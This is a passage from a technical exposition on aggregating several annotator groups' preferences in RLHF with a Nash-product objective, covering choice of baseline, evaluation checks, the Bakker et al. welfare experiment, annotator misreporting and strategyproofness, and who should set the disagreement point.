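A version that takes less compute needs no training. The developer samples, say, 64 responses to each prompt from the reference policy, scores them with every type's reward model, and finds the weights on them that maximise the sum of log gains. Equal weights represent the reference policy, so the KL penalty becomes a penalty for moving away from equal weights. Picking the single response with the largest product would test only the per-response form, and on the painkiller prompt with a refusal as the baseline, no single response gives both types a gain.

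The developer should still retrain with the two baselines that differ most. Halpern and colleagues stress that the final policy is what counts, and that strong optimisation can magnify errors that look minor in the reward model. Accurate reward models cannot replace this test because many different rewards rank the same responses in the same order, as Wang and colleagues point out.

The next table shows what to report, using the painkiller prompt without a KL penalty. Each pair gives type 1 first.

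| Baseline in training | Values | Gains over the refusal | Gains over the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (5, 5) | (4, 0) | (−1.2, 2.0) |
| Refusal | (3, 7) | (2, 2) | (−3.2, 4.0) |
| Reference policy | (6.6, 3.4) | (5.6, −1.6) | (0.4, 0.4) |

Each of the three models gives the two types equal gains over its own baseline, so a developer who reported only those gains could make any of them look fair. The losses appear only when the developer also measures each model against the other baselines.

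The share of prompts won is easier to interpret than a reward. The developer draws one answer per prompt from each of two models and counts how often a type's reward model scores the first model's answer higher, with ties counting half. On the painkiller prompt, the model trained with the reference-policy baseline beats the one trained with the refusal baseline 68% of the time for type 1 and 32% of the time for type 2. It's best to report these shares separately for prompts where the types' rewards conflict, because many uncontroversial prompts can hide the effect of the baseline.

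Three more runs check the code.

- Multiply one type's rewards by 3 and recompute the baseline's scores. The trained model should not change by more than the seeds do. If it does, the cause may be a floor in units of reward, separate standardisation of each type, or a KL penalty in the wrong place.
- Add a different random constant to one type's rewards at each prompt, and again recompute the baseline's scores. The model should not change here either. If it does, the program is probably using disagreement values left over from an earlier reward model, or from other prompts.
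- Raise one type's disagreement value and leave its rewards alone. This time the model should change, on the painkiller prompt by 0.05 in the probability of a direct answer for each unit.

### An early experiment on welfare functions

Such a test can be hard to interpret, as the 2022 experiment in which Bakker and colleagues found no reliable difference between welfare functions shows. They recruited 3,211 people in the UK and sorted them into 746 groups across training and evaluation. Each member wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. The language model, Chinchilla, then wrote consensus statements, and participants rated each one for agreement and quality on separate seven-point scales. Participants rated everything twice so that the researchers could discard inconsistent raters.

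The reward model took a question, one person's opinion and a statement as input. The researchers trained it on pairs of statements that the same person had rated more than a point apart. They then chose among 16 statements by the mean, product or minimum of its scores, and computed all three kinds of welfare from the participants' actual ratings. They expected each rule's choices to do best by that rule's own measure, but none did. In the only comparison that differed reliably from chance, statements chosen by the mean had higher minimum agreement than statements chosen by the minimum, the opposite of what they had expected.

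Ranking itself seems to have helped. On questions that divided the group, every member agreed at least somewhat with the statement in 41% of rounds when it was chosen by the mean, compared with 32% when the same model's statements were not ranked. Bakker and colleagues think the welfare functions gave similar results partly because choosing by the mean already raises the agreement of the strongest dissenter. They also acknowledge that recruiting only in the UK limited the diversity of views. In one of their main evaluations, everyone in the group started on the same side in about half of the rounds. If the comparison of welfare functions had a similar mix, about half of its questions could hardly have shown a difference between them.

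Zhong and colleagues replied in 2024. They interpret the similar results as a special case that depends on the data, and they object that Bakker and colleagues overlooked the zeros of utility, which help determine what counts as an acceptable agreement. The objection has some force. A product needs positive numbers, but a reward model trained on comparisons can output negative ones, and Bakker and colleagues describe no step that makes the scores positive. Any such step sets a zero. If it adds a large constant M to every score u, then

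log(u + M) ≈ log M + u/M,

and maximising the product is almost the same as maximising the sum. The two rules would then agree whatever the participants thought.

The choice of zero can also change which statement has the higher product of ratings. Suppose four people rate one statement 7, 7, 7 and 2, and rate another 5, 5, 5 and 5. The products are 686 and 625, so the first statement wins, as it does by the mean. If "strongly disagree" counts as 0 instead of 1, every rating falls by 1. The products are then 216 and 256, so the second statement wins, as it does by the minimum.

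But Zhong and colleagues offer an argument and no new experiment, so either explanation could be right. Anyone with the stored scores could test the two explanations by re-ranking the same 16 statements under several zeros and counting how often the winner changes. If the winner rarely changes, the statements were too similar for the zero to matter.

### Annotators who overrate the fallback

A type's outcome improves when its disagreement value rises, so annotators can help their type by overrating the fallback. In the painkiller example, type 2 truly rates the refusal at 5. If its annotators answer as though they rated it at 8, the probability of a direct answer falls from 0.30 to 0.15 and type 2's utility rises from 7 to 8.5. They mainly have to choose the refusal over the cautious answer about 12% of the time instead of 0.7%, which a reviewer would struggle to distinguish from carelessness.

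But exaggeration is risky. If type 2 claims 9 or more, no mixture of answers seems to give both types more than refusal does, so the model refuses and type 2 gets only 5. The same happens if type 1 claims 4 and type 2 claims 8. The types then get (1, 5), although honest claims would have given them (3, 7).

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied such incentives in methods that combine several annotators' rewards. They call a method strategyproof if no annotator can gain by answering according to a false reward function, whatever the others do. They prove that neither Chakraborty and colleagues' MaxMin-RLHF nor the sum-maximising version of Zhong and colleagues' method is strategyproof. Their example for the sum has two responses.

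| Response | Annotator 1, true | Annotator 1, reported | Annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| b | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

With honest answers, response a has the larger sum, and annotator 1 gets 0.5. The false report gives response b the larger sum and raises annotator 1's payoff to 0.75. The proof doesn't cover the Nash product, but the same false report also benefits annotator 1 there. With d = (0, 0), honest answers lead to response a, while the false report leads to an even mixture of a and b, whose true value to annotator 1 is 0.625.

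Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that one dishonest annotator can make the sum-based method almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. A strategyproof method removes the incentive to misreport, but in the worst case it achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare, where k is the number of annotators. Their proof relies on a voting theorem, which implies that a strategyproof method must either follow one fixed annotator or choose from a fixed pair of responses. The 1/k bound applies to average welfare, so it doesn't directly show how much of the Nash product a strategyproof method would lose.

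Their own method is only approximately strategyproof. It represents each annotator's reward as a list of numbers, one per feature of a response, and takes the median of each number across annotators. The possible gain from lying shrinks as each annotator makes more comparisons, provided the available policies can vary each feature independently. The loss from using a median instead of a mean shrinks as the number of annotators grows, so the method offers little when the parties are two or three types.

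A median is more useful within a type. Suppose four type 2 annotators rate the refusal at 5 and a fifth claims 9. The mean rises to 5.8, which lowers the probability of a direct answer to 0.26, but the median is still 5. Using the median requires enough comparisons from each annotator to estimate a separate score, and it fails if most annotators of that type exaggerate, which they all have a reason to do.

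Random dictatorship avoids the problem when it is the final rule. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that random dictatorship is strategyproof if utilities are linear in known features. A person's report matters only when that person is chosen to decide, so lying can't help. They prove the same for a rule that settles each query by a vote, because a vote records which option someone prefers but not how strongly.

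The proof no longer applies when random dictatorship only supplies the disagreement point d. For example, a reckless answer might be worth 9 to type 1 and −19 to type 2. If type 1's annotators pretend to prefer it slightly to the direct answer, d changes from (5, 5) to about (5, −4.5), and the probability of a direct answer rises from 0.5 to about 0.98.

The reference policy is harder to exploit through refusals because refusals make up only a fifth of its answers. Claiming 8 for the refusal would raise type 2's value from 3.4 to 3.7. If the baseline is a refusal, the developer can mix it in with many other replies and not tell annotators which one is the baseline. A developer who wants more direct answers could also try several baselines and publish the most convenient, so the developer should announce the baseline before training.

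### When the mixture model splits a type

Errors in the inferred types can have as much influence as dishonest annotators. With the refusal as the baseline, splitting type 2 into two identical types lowers the probability of a direct answer from 0.30 to 0.23. Population shares wᵢ, used as exponents, correct this. If type 2's share w₂ splits into s and t, then

g₂ˢ × g₂ᵗ = g₂^(s+t) = g₂^(w₂),

so the objective doesn't change. Scale invariance also survives.

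The weights do change the result when the types differ in size. On the painkiller prompt with two types, the best mixture satisfies

10p = d₁ + w₁ × (10 − d₁ − d₂).

Each type gets its disagreement value plus its share of what remains. If type 2 is only 20% of the population, p rises from 0.30 to 0.42 with refusal as the baseline. Whatever the weights, p stays between 0.1 and 0.5 with that baseline, and between 0.62 and 0.70 with the reference policy as the baseline. Mistakes about the types' sizes therefore matter less when the baseline is close to the Pareto frontier, but only because the baseline has already determined most of the outcome.

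A type's share of the annotators may differ from its share of the users, and Halpern and colleagues list generalizing from sampled annotators to a wider population as one of the steps that alignment methods have to get right. Weighting the types also doesn't remove their vetoes, so under the per-prompt form even a small false type blocks every answer if its learned reward is highest for the refusal. A reviewer should therefore ask for results with one fewer type, with one more type, and with new random starts for the mixture model.

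### What a baseline should satisfy

A developer can hold a proposed baseline to five requirements.

- The developer could deploy it. A refusal and the reference policy meet this requirement. The point (0, 0) doesn't on the painkiller prompt, so nobody can tell a type that this is what it would otherwise face.
- Comparisons can measure it. A fixed number fails, and so does gibberish. Zhong and colleagues' error bound for the Nash product requires data that cover the behaviour that sets the zero as well as the best policy. For the sum, the data only have to cover the best policy.
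- Adding responses barely changes it. The developer can add ten paraphrases and one terrible answer to the candidates and compute d again. A saved reference policy and a fixed reply don't change, but the worst response does, and so does an average over a list.
- It is hard to manipulate. The developer can raise each type's rating of the baseline by a plausible exaggeration and see how much the type gains.
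- The developer can justify it to the type it serves worst. With the refusal that is type 1, and the developer can truthfully say that the model would otherwise decline, if that is really the policy. With the reference policy it is type 2, which can object that it never agreed to the demonstrations.

No candidate disagreement point does well on all five requirements. Refusal meets the first three but is easy to overrate, and the reference policy is harder to manipulate but protects the status quo. An explanation of which requirement the developer gave up, and why, is more useful to a reviewer than a claim that the baseline is neutral.

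### Who should set it

The developer should propose the baseline because it knows what would really happen without an agreement. That knowledge is a weaker reason to let it decide alone, since it also has preferences about the result. Letting the types choose seems fairer, but on the painkiller prompt type 1 would choose the reference policy and type 2 the refusal. If they bargained over the baseline, they would need another baseline for that bargain. Halpern and colleagues describe a similar regress in constitutional AI, where written principles guide training. Those principles come from combining people's preferences, and someone still has to resolve conflicts between the principles. At some point a person or institution has to decide without a further bargain, and for dangerous subjects that could reasonably be a regulator.

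Some would avoid choosing a disagreement point by maximising a sum of utilities, which doesn't require one. Wojtowicz and colleagues justify weighted sums with a theorem John Harsanyi proved in 1955. If society's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. The Nash product violates the axioms, because with d = (0, 0) it ranks an even mixture of the direct and cautious answers above either answer alone. Someone who values giving each type a chance will see this as a strength of the product and a reason to doubt the axioms.

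Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights, and choosing them means comparing the types' scales. The developer could ask annotators how much each question matters to them, but annotators could exaggerate that too. The developer could instead rescale each type's rewards so that its favourite answer is worth exactly one unit more than the baseline. In the painkiller example, maximizing the sum then always selects the cautious answer if the baseline is the refusal, and always selects the direct answer if the baseline is the reference policy. The same change moves the Nash solution only from 30% direct answers to 66%.
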